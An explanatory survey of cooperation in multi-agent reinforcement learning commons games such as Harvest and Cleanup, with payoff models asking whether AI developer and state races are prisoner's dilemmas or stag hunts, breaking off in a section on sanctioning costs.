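# Cooperation mechanisms in multi-agent reinforcement learning commons games and their transfer to AI developer races

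## Harvest and Cleanup: the games in which learning agents face a shared resource

Economists call fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing pastures common-pool resources, because it is hard to keep people out of them and whatever one user takes leaves less for everyone else. In theory, self-interested users will deplete them, since each user keeps all of what it takes while the whole community bears the damage to the stock. Real communities sometimes avoid this, and social scientists have studied how for decades, in the field and in the laboratory. Since 2017, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have studied the same problem with software agents. They put a group of agents in a simulated orchard, let each one learn by trial and error, and look for additions to the setup that keep the group from ruining the orchard.

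The orchard is an example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting, or fears being exploited if it cooperates, yet all do better if all cooperate. Competition among companies or states to build advanced AI may be another, if skipping safety work brings speed and being first brings a large prize. How well a remedy from the orchard would transfer to that race depends on details of the simulation, such as what each agent can see and how fast apples grow back. Most of the evidence comes from two games, Harvest and Cleanup, either as described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) or in close variants. Both were still standard tests in late 2026, when *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) used them.

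### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The agent's objective is a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

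V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the expected value and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

A Markov game extends this to several players. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each player. ("Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and not on earlier ones.) In Harvest and Cleanup, the players see only part of the state, a window of 15 by 15 grid cells around themselves. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL, trains all the players at once. This is harder than training one agent because each agent's environment includes the other agents, which keep changing.

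### The rules of the two orchards

In Harvest, five agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. The map resets after each 1,000-step episode. A picked apple can grow back, and its chance of doing so at each step depends on how many apples are within two moves of the empty site: 0 for none, 0.005 for one, 0.02 for two and 0.05 for three or more. A patch picked bare therefore stays bare for the rest of the episode.

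A small example shows how this affects incentives. Four apple sites form a two-by-two block, far from any others, so every site is within two moves of the other three.

| Apples left standing | Chance that each empty site regrows, per step | Expected new apples in the patch, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents that always leave three apples in a patch get a new one every 20 steps on average, or about 45 over the last 900 steps of an episode. If one agent takes those three apples at step 100, nothing grows there again, and the group loses the roughly 45 apples it could have harvested later.

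The agent that takes the three apples can still come out ahead. Its fifth of the 45 apples would have been nine, but that beats three only if the other four agents also hold back and apples hundreds of steps away count in full. If one of the others is going to strip the patch anyway, the choice is between three apples and none. Discounting also favors taking them. At γ = 0.99, a steady flow of 0.05 apples per step is worth about five apples now to an agent that has the patch to itself, so that agent should leave the three apples alone. When five agents share the patch, the same flow is worth about one apple to each, so each does better by taking the three.

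Experiments fit this arithmetic fairly well. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built the original commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* and found that an agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a related map while adding players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the orchard going in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven stripped it. The threshold of five surely depends on the map and the growth rates, which differ between versions (the 2017 game had twelve agents and faster regrowth).

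Unlike Harvest, Cleanup requires agents to work to keep the apples growing. The apples grow in a field supplied with water by a river some distance away. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the surface. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and reaches zero at 40% coverage. Episodes begin with the river just past this level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans it. Cleaning earns no reward in itself, and the agent that does it has to leave the field, where others pick the apples its work produces.

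Social scientists would call Harvest a commons dilemma, in which individuals benefit by depleting a shared resource, and Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which individuals make a personal sacrifice to provide one. Agents cooperate in Harvest by harvesting less and in Cleanup by cleaning. In both games, each agent can also use a beam to fine another.

### When a game counts as a social dilemma

In the textbook social dilemma, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection or being exploited (R > P and R > S), but players must still have some reason to defect. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures the two possible reasons as T − R, called greed, and P − S, called fear. Chicken has only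 greed, Stag Hunt has only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives measured values for a two-agent version of Harvest in which defectors also stun their rival. Per time step, R was about 0.3, P about 0.06, T about 0.9 and S about −0.01. That makes greed 0.6 and fear 0.07, so the temptation to exploit a restrained partner was much larger than the cost of being the restrained one. (Some definitions add that 2R must exceed T + S, so that taking turns at exploitation does not beat steady cooperation. These figures fail that test.)

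In Harvest, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over hundreds of steps that an agent has to learn, not a single action it can choose. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) therefore treated entire learned policies as the two choices, cooperate and defect, and estimated the payoffs by simulation. In one of its games, where two wolves hunt a prey, the estimated payoffs formed each of the three classic dilemmas under different settings.

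Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to N players. Sort the policies into a cooperating set and a defecting set. Let R_c(ℓ) be the average payoff of the cooperators when ℓ players in total cooperate, and R_d(ℓ) the average payoff of the defectors. It is easiest to look at this from the position of one player deciding what to do while x of the others cooperate. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, write that player's payoff as C(x) = R_c(x + 1) if it cooperates and D(x) = R_d(x) if it defects. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

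1. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection: C(N − 1) > D(0).
2. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to being the lone cooperator: C(N − 1) > C(0).
3. There is fear, meaning D(x) > C(x) when x is small, or greed, meaning D(x) > C(x) when x is large, or both.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the two curves against x. At each value of x, the gap between the curves is what a player gains or loses by switching while the others do not. If D lies above C everywhere, each player does best to defect whatever the others do, and the group settles at the left end, where nobody cooperates. This is a dilemma because the right end of C, where everyone cooperates, is higher than the left end of D. If the curves cross and D is higher only at the left, cooperation holds once enough players have joined. If D is higher only at the right, the group tends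 towards a mixture in which some players cooperate and the rest benefit from their effort.

To draw the diagram for Harvest, Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators by blocking some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. For Cleanup, they produced free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean. Other teams used other methods and got different curves. Willis and colleagues found that defecting in Harvest earns an agent more than cooperating, however many others cooperate. *OpenSocialJax* found the same with a language model, GPT-6-Luna, as the player, told to care either about the group or about its own score. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found fear in Harvest but no greed, meaning no temptation to defect when everyone else cooperates. Both *SocialJax* and *OpenSocialJax* found greed in Cleanup. *OpenSocialJax* found no fear there, because there are no apples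 without cleaning, so a lone cleaner among defectors earns more than a defector among defectors. It seems safest to read Harvest as a game in which restraint is risky, and Cleanup as one in which the work needs doing but each agent would rather leave it to others.

Both games are also intertemporal sequential social dilemmas, meaning that defection is the best policy over any sufficiently short horizon, whatever the other agents do. In Harvest, an agent is rewarded as soon as it collects an apple, but the patch goes bare only later.

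### Why selfish learners fail

Perolat and colleagues followed a group of twelve agents through training. At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. Over some 900 episodes they learned to head for the densest patches, and then the stock collapsed. At the worst point they were collecting less than half as many apples per episode as when they had known nothing. Each agent had become better at picking apples and all of them were poorer for it. (This group later recovered, by using a beam to knock one another out of the game for a while.)

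Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why agents like these have trouble. The first is collective action, because a good outcome requires several agents to change their behaviour together. The second is temporal credit assignment, the problem of connecting an action with a consequence much later. Learning such connections from noisy rewards is slow and error-prone even for an agent acting alone.

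The two reasons occur together in Harvest, but other results separate them. The single agent on Perolat's small map faced delayed consequences and no rivals, and it learned restraint, so delay alone does not always prevent restraint. Willis and colleagues studied a third game in which delay was enough to cause failure. Red mushrooms pay 1 to whoever eats them, and green ones pay 2 split among all five agents. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent, because the other agents later eat the extra green ones and share the reward. The agents therefore had no real conflict of interest, but those trained with all five players from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because the payoff from green ones came too late for the learning algorithm to pick up.

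*OpenSocialJax*, by contrast, describes an agent that understands the delay and fails anyway. Eight language models played variants of both games with hidden rules, in teams of five copies of the same model, over five trials on the same map. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly inferred that it should wait for apples to regrow, and its orchards lasted much longer than those of the other models. From the third trial on, though, almost all of its copies concluded from experience that holding back did not help them, because others took the apples first. When Guo and colleagues put one copy in a team with four different models, it stopped holding back, and the orchard was depleted as quickly as in the other models' own teams. No team of any model kept an orchard alive for a full trial. These agents wrote notes and could reason explicitly about the future, so better foresight does not seem to be enough on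 its own. They also had no way to talk to one another, and talking is one of the main things people do in the same position.

### Why not reward the group's total?

One fix is to give every agent the sum of everyone's rewards, which removes the conflict of interest and often helps a great deal. In *SocialJax*, agents trained on their own rewards reached a mean return of 67 on the open Harvest map, while agents trained on a common reward reached 420. In Cleanup, the mean returns were 0 with individual rewards and 970 with a common reward.

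An agent can learn very little about its own part in the result from a common reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe two consequences in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. An agent gets spurious rewards for things its teammates did out of its sight, and some agents become "lazy". In their example, two football players on the same team are rewarded only for the number of goals. The weaker player's shots usually lower the score, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Both problems get worse as the group grows.

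In Cleanup, Guo and colleagues got their best return, 1,780, with partial sharing, when an agent gained half as much from a teammate's apple as from its own. This was nearly double the return under full sharing. On the open Harvest map, full sharing remained the best setting. Willis and colleagues, using seven agents, got their best results in both games when each agent kept between a quarter and a third of its own reward, compared with a seventh under full sharing.

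Hughes and colleagues also object that agents trained on the group reward adapt to the particular partners they trained with, and that in realistic settings nobody may be able to observe the group's total reward. Their main objection is that the group reward assumes away the problem of how parties with separate interests come to cooperate. This objection is strongest outside the simulator, where nobody can replace a company's or government's objective with the group's total, as a programmer can do for an agent in one line of code.

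### How to measure a group

Since individual scores can mislead, Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures of how a group is doing. For N agents over an episode of T steps, with Rⁱ the total reward of agent i:

- Collective return, or efficiency, is the sum of all rewards per time step: U = Σᵢ Rⁱ / T.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N Σᵢ Rⁱ). It equals 1 if all agents earn the same. If one agent out of five takes everything, it is 0.2.
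- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and an orchard stripped bare by step 100 scores below 100.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, as opposed to sitting out a penalty after another agent has tagged them. With twelve agents and no tagging it is 12.

For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues also measure contribution to the public good by counting the waste cells that agents clean. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) still uses the four measures from 2017.

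These measures do not always move together. As Perolat's twelve agents recovered from the collapse, return and sustainability rose while peace fell, because agents were constantly knocking each other out, which left fewer of them picking apples at any one time. A single measure can also make a group look more successful than it is. In *SocialJax*, some agents with strongly altruistic rewards left apples for others, but nobody ate them, so the orchard looked healthy even though the return was lower than it could have been.

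### Changing the agents or changing the game

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to get self-interested learners to cooperate. The designer can leave the game as it is and add an intrinsic reward to what the agents earn from it, so that r = r(game) + r(intrinsic). Or the designer can leave the agents selfish and extend the game with new actions, new information or new ways to transfer reward. The difference matters for any comparison with companies and states, because no designer can set their motives but their rules can be changed.

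Two of the five mechanisms researchers have tried most are intrinsic rewards. Inequity aversion lowers an agent's reward when others get more than it does, which works like envy, or when it gets more than others, which works like guilt. An influence reward gives an agent extra reward for actions that change what other agents do.

Sanctioning and contracting are part of a game's rules. A sanction is an act that lowers another agent's payoff or removes that agent from play, usually at some loss to the agent that uses it. A contract is an agreement between agents to transfer reward depending on what they do.

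With reputation, agents adjust their conduct to others' past contributions. The rules determine whether those contributions are visible, and agents may also need an intrinsic reward to care about them. The other mechanisms also combine rules and intrinsic rewards in practice. Envious agents in Harvest, for instance, protect the orchard by fining those who overpick, which they can do only because the rules give them a beam.

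## The developer race as a game, and how it differs from a commons

Whether these mechanisms would help with AI development depends on the game that developers are in. In a developer race, developers who skip safety work move faster, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Real competition may not work this way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that latecomers to a market often do better than the first company in it, partly because they can free-ride on its research. If this is true of AI, speed is worth less and developers have less reason to skip safety work. Models of the race assume that being first is an advantage, so they describe the more worrying case.

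### Safe, Unsafe and a prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a race model that later researchers adapted for experiments with people and with language models. Two developers compete over W rounds, and in each round each of them chooses one of two moves. Safe means slower development with precautions, and Unsafe means faster development without them. The other quantities are:

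- s, the speed of Unsafe development. Safe development has speed 1 and s is greater than 1, so a developer that is always Unsafe finishes in W/s rounds.
- c, the cost that a Safe developer pays in each round.
- b, the income from AI products in each round, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed.
- B, the prize for finishing first, which is much larger than b. Developers that finish together split it.
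- p, the setback risk, which is the probability that a developer that is always Unsafe loses everything it has gained. A developer that is Unsafe half the time runs half the risk.

Han and colleagues also allow for a chance that unsafe work comes to light and earns nothing that round, a simple kind of sanction. Without it, the payoffs in a single round are:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
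|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

Unsafe pays more in both columns, so the setback risk is the only reason to play Safe.

Han and colleagues modelled a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy others who earn more, so the model does not assume that developers work out the best strategy. They found that which behaviour takes over depends on how large the prize is relative to ordinary income.

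Suppose the prize B is so large that b and c hardly matter. Two Safe developers split B after W rounds. Two Unsafe developers split it s times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Mutual Safe therefore has the higher payoff per round if p > 1 − 1/s. But Safe conduct spreads only if it does better than Unsafe conduct against an even mixture of the two. A Safe developer gets half the prize against a Safe rival and none against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and it arrives s times sooner, but the developer again keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

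With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, the population ends up Unsafe, although every developer would earn more if all were Safe. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm, because developers all earn more from Unsafe development. But the model leaves out people outside the race whom a setback might hurt, so this seems a weak argument against regulating a technology that could injure the public.

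If the prize is very distant, income per round matters more and the problem can reverse. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, mutual Unsafe gives developers a higher payoff than mutual Safe until p reaches 0.5. But a developer that starts Safe and then copies its rival's last move has the advantage over an Unsafe one once p exceeds 0.25. Between those values, the population is more cautious than is best for its payoff. So it matters a good deal whether AI development has a finish line. Askell and colleagues think it may not, and that companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. They add that this would still reward speed, especially when the gap between companies is small.

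### A race between two companies, with numbers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, assigned values to the model's parameters so that people could play it. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same two-player game. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a company earns 1.0 per round if both companies are Safe and 2.0 if both are Unsafe. If only one is Unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its Safe rival earns 0.6.

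A Safe move takes a company one step forward and an Unsafe move takes it one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and companies that tie get 50 each. In the original model, going fast ended the race sooner, but here it only puts a company ahead.

The setback comes at the end, and only a winner or tied winner can suffer it. Its probability is p times the share of rounds in which that company was Unsafe, and it wipes out all the company's earnings. A company that finishes behind keeps its earnings no matter how often it was Unsafe.

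Now suppose that each company is either always Safe or always Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han derive the expected totals:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 50 + 9 × 1.0 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p) | (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2.0) = 68(1 − p) |

The kind of game this is depends on p:

| Setback risk p | Situation |
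|---|---|
| Below about 0.13 | No dilemma. Both companies are better off if both are Unsafe. |
| About 0.13 to 0.51 | Prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both were Safe, but each gains by being Unsafe whatever the other does. |
| About 0.51 to 0.92 | Stag hunt, or assurance problem. Safe is the best reply to Safe, and Unsafe is the best reply to Unsafe. |
| Above about 0.92 | No dilemma. Safe is best whatever the other does. |

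Greed, the gain from exploiting a Safe rival, is 121.6(1 − p) − 59. Fear, the loss from being Safe against an Unsafe rival, is 68(1 − p) − 5.4. At p = 0.3, greed is about 26 and fear about 42, and fear is larger at any risk above zero. In the two-agent version of Harvest, by contrast, greed was far larger than fear. A company in this race has more to lose from wrongly trusting a rival than to gain from betraying one, which suggests that reassurance about rivals' intentions should matter a lot.

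In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, a setback hurts only the company that suffers it. They list this among the limits of their study because real safety failures can harm other developers and the public. Their paper does not work out what happens if one company's setback ruins both, but this can be calculated from their numbers. If each Unsafe company that wins or ties draws its setback independently, and either setback wipes out both companies' earnings, a lone Unsafe company still expects 121.6(1 − p) because there is still only one draw. Its temptation to race is therefore unchanged. Two Unsafe companies have to survive two draws, so each expects 68(1 − p)². That falls below the 59 each would earn if both were Safe once p passes about 0.07, so the prisoner's dilemma begins there instead of at 0.13. It still ends at 0.51.

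Han and colleagues modelled a milder form of shared harm, in which an Unsafe developer's disaster takes away some or all of a Safe rival's payoff, but two Unsafe developers cannot harm each other this way. The point at which mutual Safe becomes better for the pair therefore does not change.

More competitors make Safe conduct less likely in both models. When Han and colleagues put five developers in the race for a large prize, the risk needed for Safe conduct to spread rose from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe developer, which then wins. For the numerical game, Pham and colleagues give payoffs for N companies, k of them Safe. With D = k + s(N − k), a Safe company earns b/D − c per round and an Unsafe one earns sb/D.

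In another new calculation, which applies these formulas to five companies and leaves the other numbers unchanged, each company expects 18.2 if all are always Safe and 27.2(1 − p) if all are always Unsafe. A lone Unsafe company expects 109.8(1 − p). For p between about 0.33 and 0.83, every company would prefer that all be Safe, but each would gain by switching to Unsafe alone. This range starts at a higher p than before because five companies pay for safety out of the same fixed market, and it ends at a higher p because the lone racer takes a prize that would otherwise be split five ways. If any one company's setback ruins all five, the range starts at about 0.08 and covers most of the possible values of p.

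### Is the real race a prisoner's dilemma?

The answer affects which remedies could work. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by racing even if it is certain that its rivals will hold back, so an agreement needs penalties or payments large enough to make racing the worse choice. In a stag hunt, a developer that is certain its rivals will hold back has no reason to race, so the difficulty is giving it that assurance.

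*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, at the same time as the other, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of acceleration, both tend to accelerate. They can then get stuck, because neither gains by slowing down alone, although both would gain by slowing down together. In the model, cooperation becomes more stable if the perceived downsides of accelerating exceed the advantage of being first.

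*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two defenders of the view it argues against. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind permanently, and that any arms-control agreement would be unstable because it would be too easy to break out of. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison because a country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve in case of attack. If AGI is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, Ash argued, building it is the same as using it, and a country that abstained has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence works only for those who put the chance of catastrophe well above 50%.

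The essay replies with a small model. If a side wins the race with its AI under control, it gains W and the other side loses W. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI, a catastrophe in which both sides lose D. If neither side builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone therefore expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and it reaches 50% only if D is no greater than W. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more.

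The crossover does not depend on how bad losing would be, which seems to be the best answer to Aschenbrenner and Ash. Possible domination by a rival is a strong reason to race if the rival is racing, but it is no reason to race against one that has stopped. A reader of the essay replied that some people may value winning as much as they fear catastrophe, for instance if they expect AI to save them from dying of old age. Their crossover would be near 50%, which is closer to the level Ash has in mind but still below it.

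Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that states face a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that existential risk that accumulates during a geopolitical race could create conditions for cooperation.

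In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically, and models this as a pre-emption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Both results make it less likely that danger alone will stop a race. But mutual racing is also a stable outcome of a stag hunt, so observing that developers race does not show which game they are in.

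Part of the disagreement arises because the two models offer different choices. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so the countries in their model choose how carefully to build it. In the essay's model, both can choose not to build it. An agreement to stop could well have different payoffs from an agreement to take more care, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other.

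The parties may also face different incentives from each other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states of unequal capability that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, the winner's advantage, how certain the states are that superintelligence can be built, and how bad they think a loss of control would be. They find four possible situations:

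- Harmony, where both states prefer to pause whatever the other does.
- Trust, where each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- Pre-emption, where both race.
- Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Pre-emption is most likely when the leader and the laggard are nearly level. Subversion is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. The laggard would race even if it knew the leader had stopped, so reassuring it would not help.

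The stag-hunt argument also has a weakness in the two-company game, where the stag hunt between risk levels of 0.51 and 0.92 exists only if each company must always play Safe or always play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also considered companies that open with either move and then copy their rival. With these strategies allowed, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9), because a company can play Unsafe once, match its rival's Safe moves from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with p = 0.9, that company has a 10% risk of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 if it always plays Safe.

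At p = 0.9, the only equilibrium among the four strategies is to start Safe and then copy the rival. This strategy works partly because, against an Unsafe opponent, it leaves a company half a step behind, where it cannot suffer a setback. The company would lose this protection if the winner's setback ruined both companies.

A developer may have good reason to avoid an all-out race and still gain by skipping one safety precaution. How far this applies to real companies depends on whether a narrow lead captures most of the benefit, which is an assumption built into the game. If it does, developers need assurance against small violations as well as large ones, and small ones are probably harder to detect. The claim that racing is always a developer's best choice looks too strong, at least for anyone who takes seriously the risk estimates of some developers' own leaders. But the conclusion that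 developers only need to trust each other would be too optimistic.

### What the orchard supplies and the race may not

Restraint in Harvest produces more apples, whereas a company that holds back in the race avoids a setback but produces nothing extra. Rewards in the race also depend much more on position. An agent that collects slightly fewer apples than its neighbor is slightly poorer, whereas a company that finishes half a step behind loses the entire prize. These differences are in the payoffs themselves. Harvest and Cleanup also come with conditions that are easy to overlook because the researcher provides them:

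- Closed membership. The agents that start an episode are the ones that finish it, and no newcomer arrives to eat what they saved. In AI, a new company or state can enter, and restraint by the leaders makes entry more attractive. Entry matters even if the newcomers bring no new resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same pool among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed.
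- Similar power. Every agent moves equally fast and carries the same beam. Developers differ in computing power, money and talent, and a weak one may be unable to hurt a strong one. Inequality does not always make matters worse, however. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that the conflict between individual and collective interest shrank in simulated races where some participants had far more connections and influence than others.
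- Visible acts. An agent in Harvest can see a neighbor take the last apple, provided it happens nearby. Much safety work happens inside companies, and skipping it may leave no trace that a rival could observe. Askell and colleagues doubt that even customers can judge how safe a complex AI system is.
- A resource that regrows. Restraint in the orchard can pay for itself again and again. A prize for being first goes to one winner, once. A perpetual race would be closer to the orchard in this respect.
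- Resets after collapse. A stripped orchard is full again at the start of the next episode, and Perolat's agents went through hundreds of episodes before they recovered from theirs. Developers might not survive their first collapse, let alone learn from it.
- Rewards set by a designer. A programmer can rewrite an agent's motives, but outside the simulator people can change only the rules. Governments can do that for companies, but Abraham and colleagues treat governments as competitors in the race too.

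Some of these conditions hold in the race models but not in real races. In the two-player game, the companies are equally capable, no third company can enter, and each company sees the other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Anything that depends on those conditions is therefore likely to work less well in real races than in that game.

Developers can also talk, sign agreements and go to court, which the agents in the orchard cannot. Fernández Domingos and Han say their game leaves out features of real races such as public signals, regulation and concern for reputation. A mechanism that fails among simulated agents could still work among companies if one of these provides what the simulation lacked.

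### Three questions for each mechanism

A fine in Harvest and a fine from a regulator have a name in common, and that tells us little about whether they would have the same effect. For each mechanism, it helps to ask:

1. What does the causal work in the game? Researchers can often find out by removing one part of the mechanism and seeing whether cooperation survives.
2. Which institution among developers or states would do the same work? Such an institution is the mechanism's counterpart, whatever people call it.
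3. Which condition that the result depended on is missing from the race?

Reward sharing, the simplest fix in the orchard, removes the conflict of interest there, and a similar change would have a large effect in the two-company race. Suppose the companies split the prize equally, whoever wins, and keep their own income from each round. A lone Unsafe company then expects 71.6(1 − p) instead of 121.6(1 − p), and its Safe rival gets 55.4 instead of 5.4. The race is now a prisoner's dilemma only when p is between 0.13 and 0.18, instead of between 0.13 and 0.51. When p is above about 0.19, Safe is best whatever the other company does.

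A merger would be one counterpart, since the merged company has no rival to beat, and a binding agreement to divide the prize would be another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

A developer race has no designer who can impose a split of the prize. Rival companies would have to accept the split before they knew who would win, and someone would have to enforce it against the winner afterwards. The winner would have the most to gain by backing out and, if the prize is as large as the racers believe, might also be the hardest to compel.

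## Sanctioning: fines, exclusion and who can impose them

A promise to go slowly or to share the prize is worth little unless breaking it costs something. In the orchard, agents can impose costs on one another with a beam, and researchers usually call this punishment. The word covers three different acts:

- Exclusion removes a rival from play, for a while or for good.
- A fine lowers a rival's score but leaves it in play.
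- A penalty is a fine for breaking a rule, so anyone who keeps the rule can avoid it.

In a commons game, an agent can use a beam to exclude or fine any other agent for any reason, so the beam itself doesn't determine which conduct is punished. Fines start to work as penalties when agents agree on which conduct deserves one, which they also have to learn. Similarly, a sanction gives an AI developer a reason to be careful only if being careful helps the developer avoid it.

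### How exclusion saved an orchard

In the experiment by Perolat and colleagues, twelve agents ruined their orchard and then restored it by excluding one another. Each agent could fire a beam, 10 squares long and five wide, that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. A hit did not directly change any agent's score, but the target could not pick during those steps, and the shooter lost the time it spent chasing and aiming.

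Perolat and colleagues divide the training into three phases:

- Naivety, until about episode 900. Agents gained nothing from firing and soon stopped.
- Tragedy, from about episode 900. The stock collapsed, leaving no apples by the middle of an episode.
- Maturity, from about episode 1,500. Agents took up the beam again, at first to keep rivals away from the last few apples. Later they also fired when apples were more plentiful. The group's return and the sustainability of its harvest climbed back to slightly above where they had started.

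The recovery came from having fewer harvesters at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently emptied the orchard before the episode ended. This explanation fits Willis and colleagues' finding that small groups kept a similar orchard going while larger ones stripped it. It works even if no agent singled out overpickers and no target learned from being hit.

Agents also fired the beam more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent did better with the beam than without it, regardless of how many others used theirs, so all twelve fire in equilibrium. The average return would have been highest if only five had fired.

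In another version of the experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvest there sustainably, collecting more apples than they did. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. An agent that controls a territory keeps whatever it saves, so it has the same reason for restraint as an agent playing alone.

Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent a time-out beam again and varied the layout of the walls. Inequality was highest where each region had a single entrance, because such regions are easy to guard. The first agent to learn to guard one took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer. Adding entrances or removing the walls eliminated the advantage of being first. A rich region with one entrance is probably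 the closest thing in these experiments to the prize in a developer race.

### The price of punishing

Other studies use a fine instead of a time-out, and the points lost by the punisher and the target differ widely between them. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest and Cleanup, a hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had both people and agents play Cleanup with a ticketing tool that took 4 points from the user and 40 from the target. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), punishers lose more than their targets.

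| Study | Cost to the punisher | Loss to the target | Points taken per point spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Time spent aiming | 25 steps out of play | Not applicable |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| McKee and colleagues | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | 10, before a refund of 7 or 12 for punishing a defector | 3 | 0.3, before the refund |

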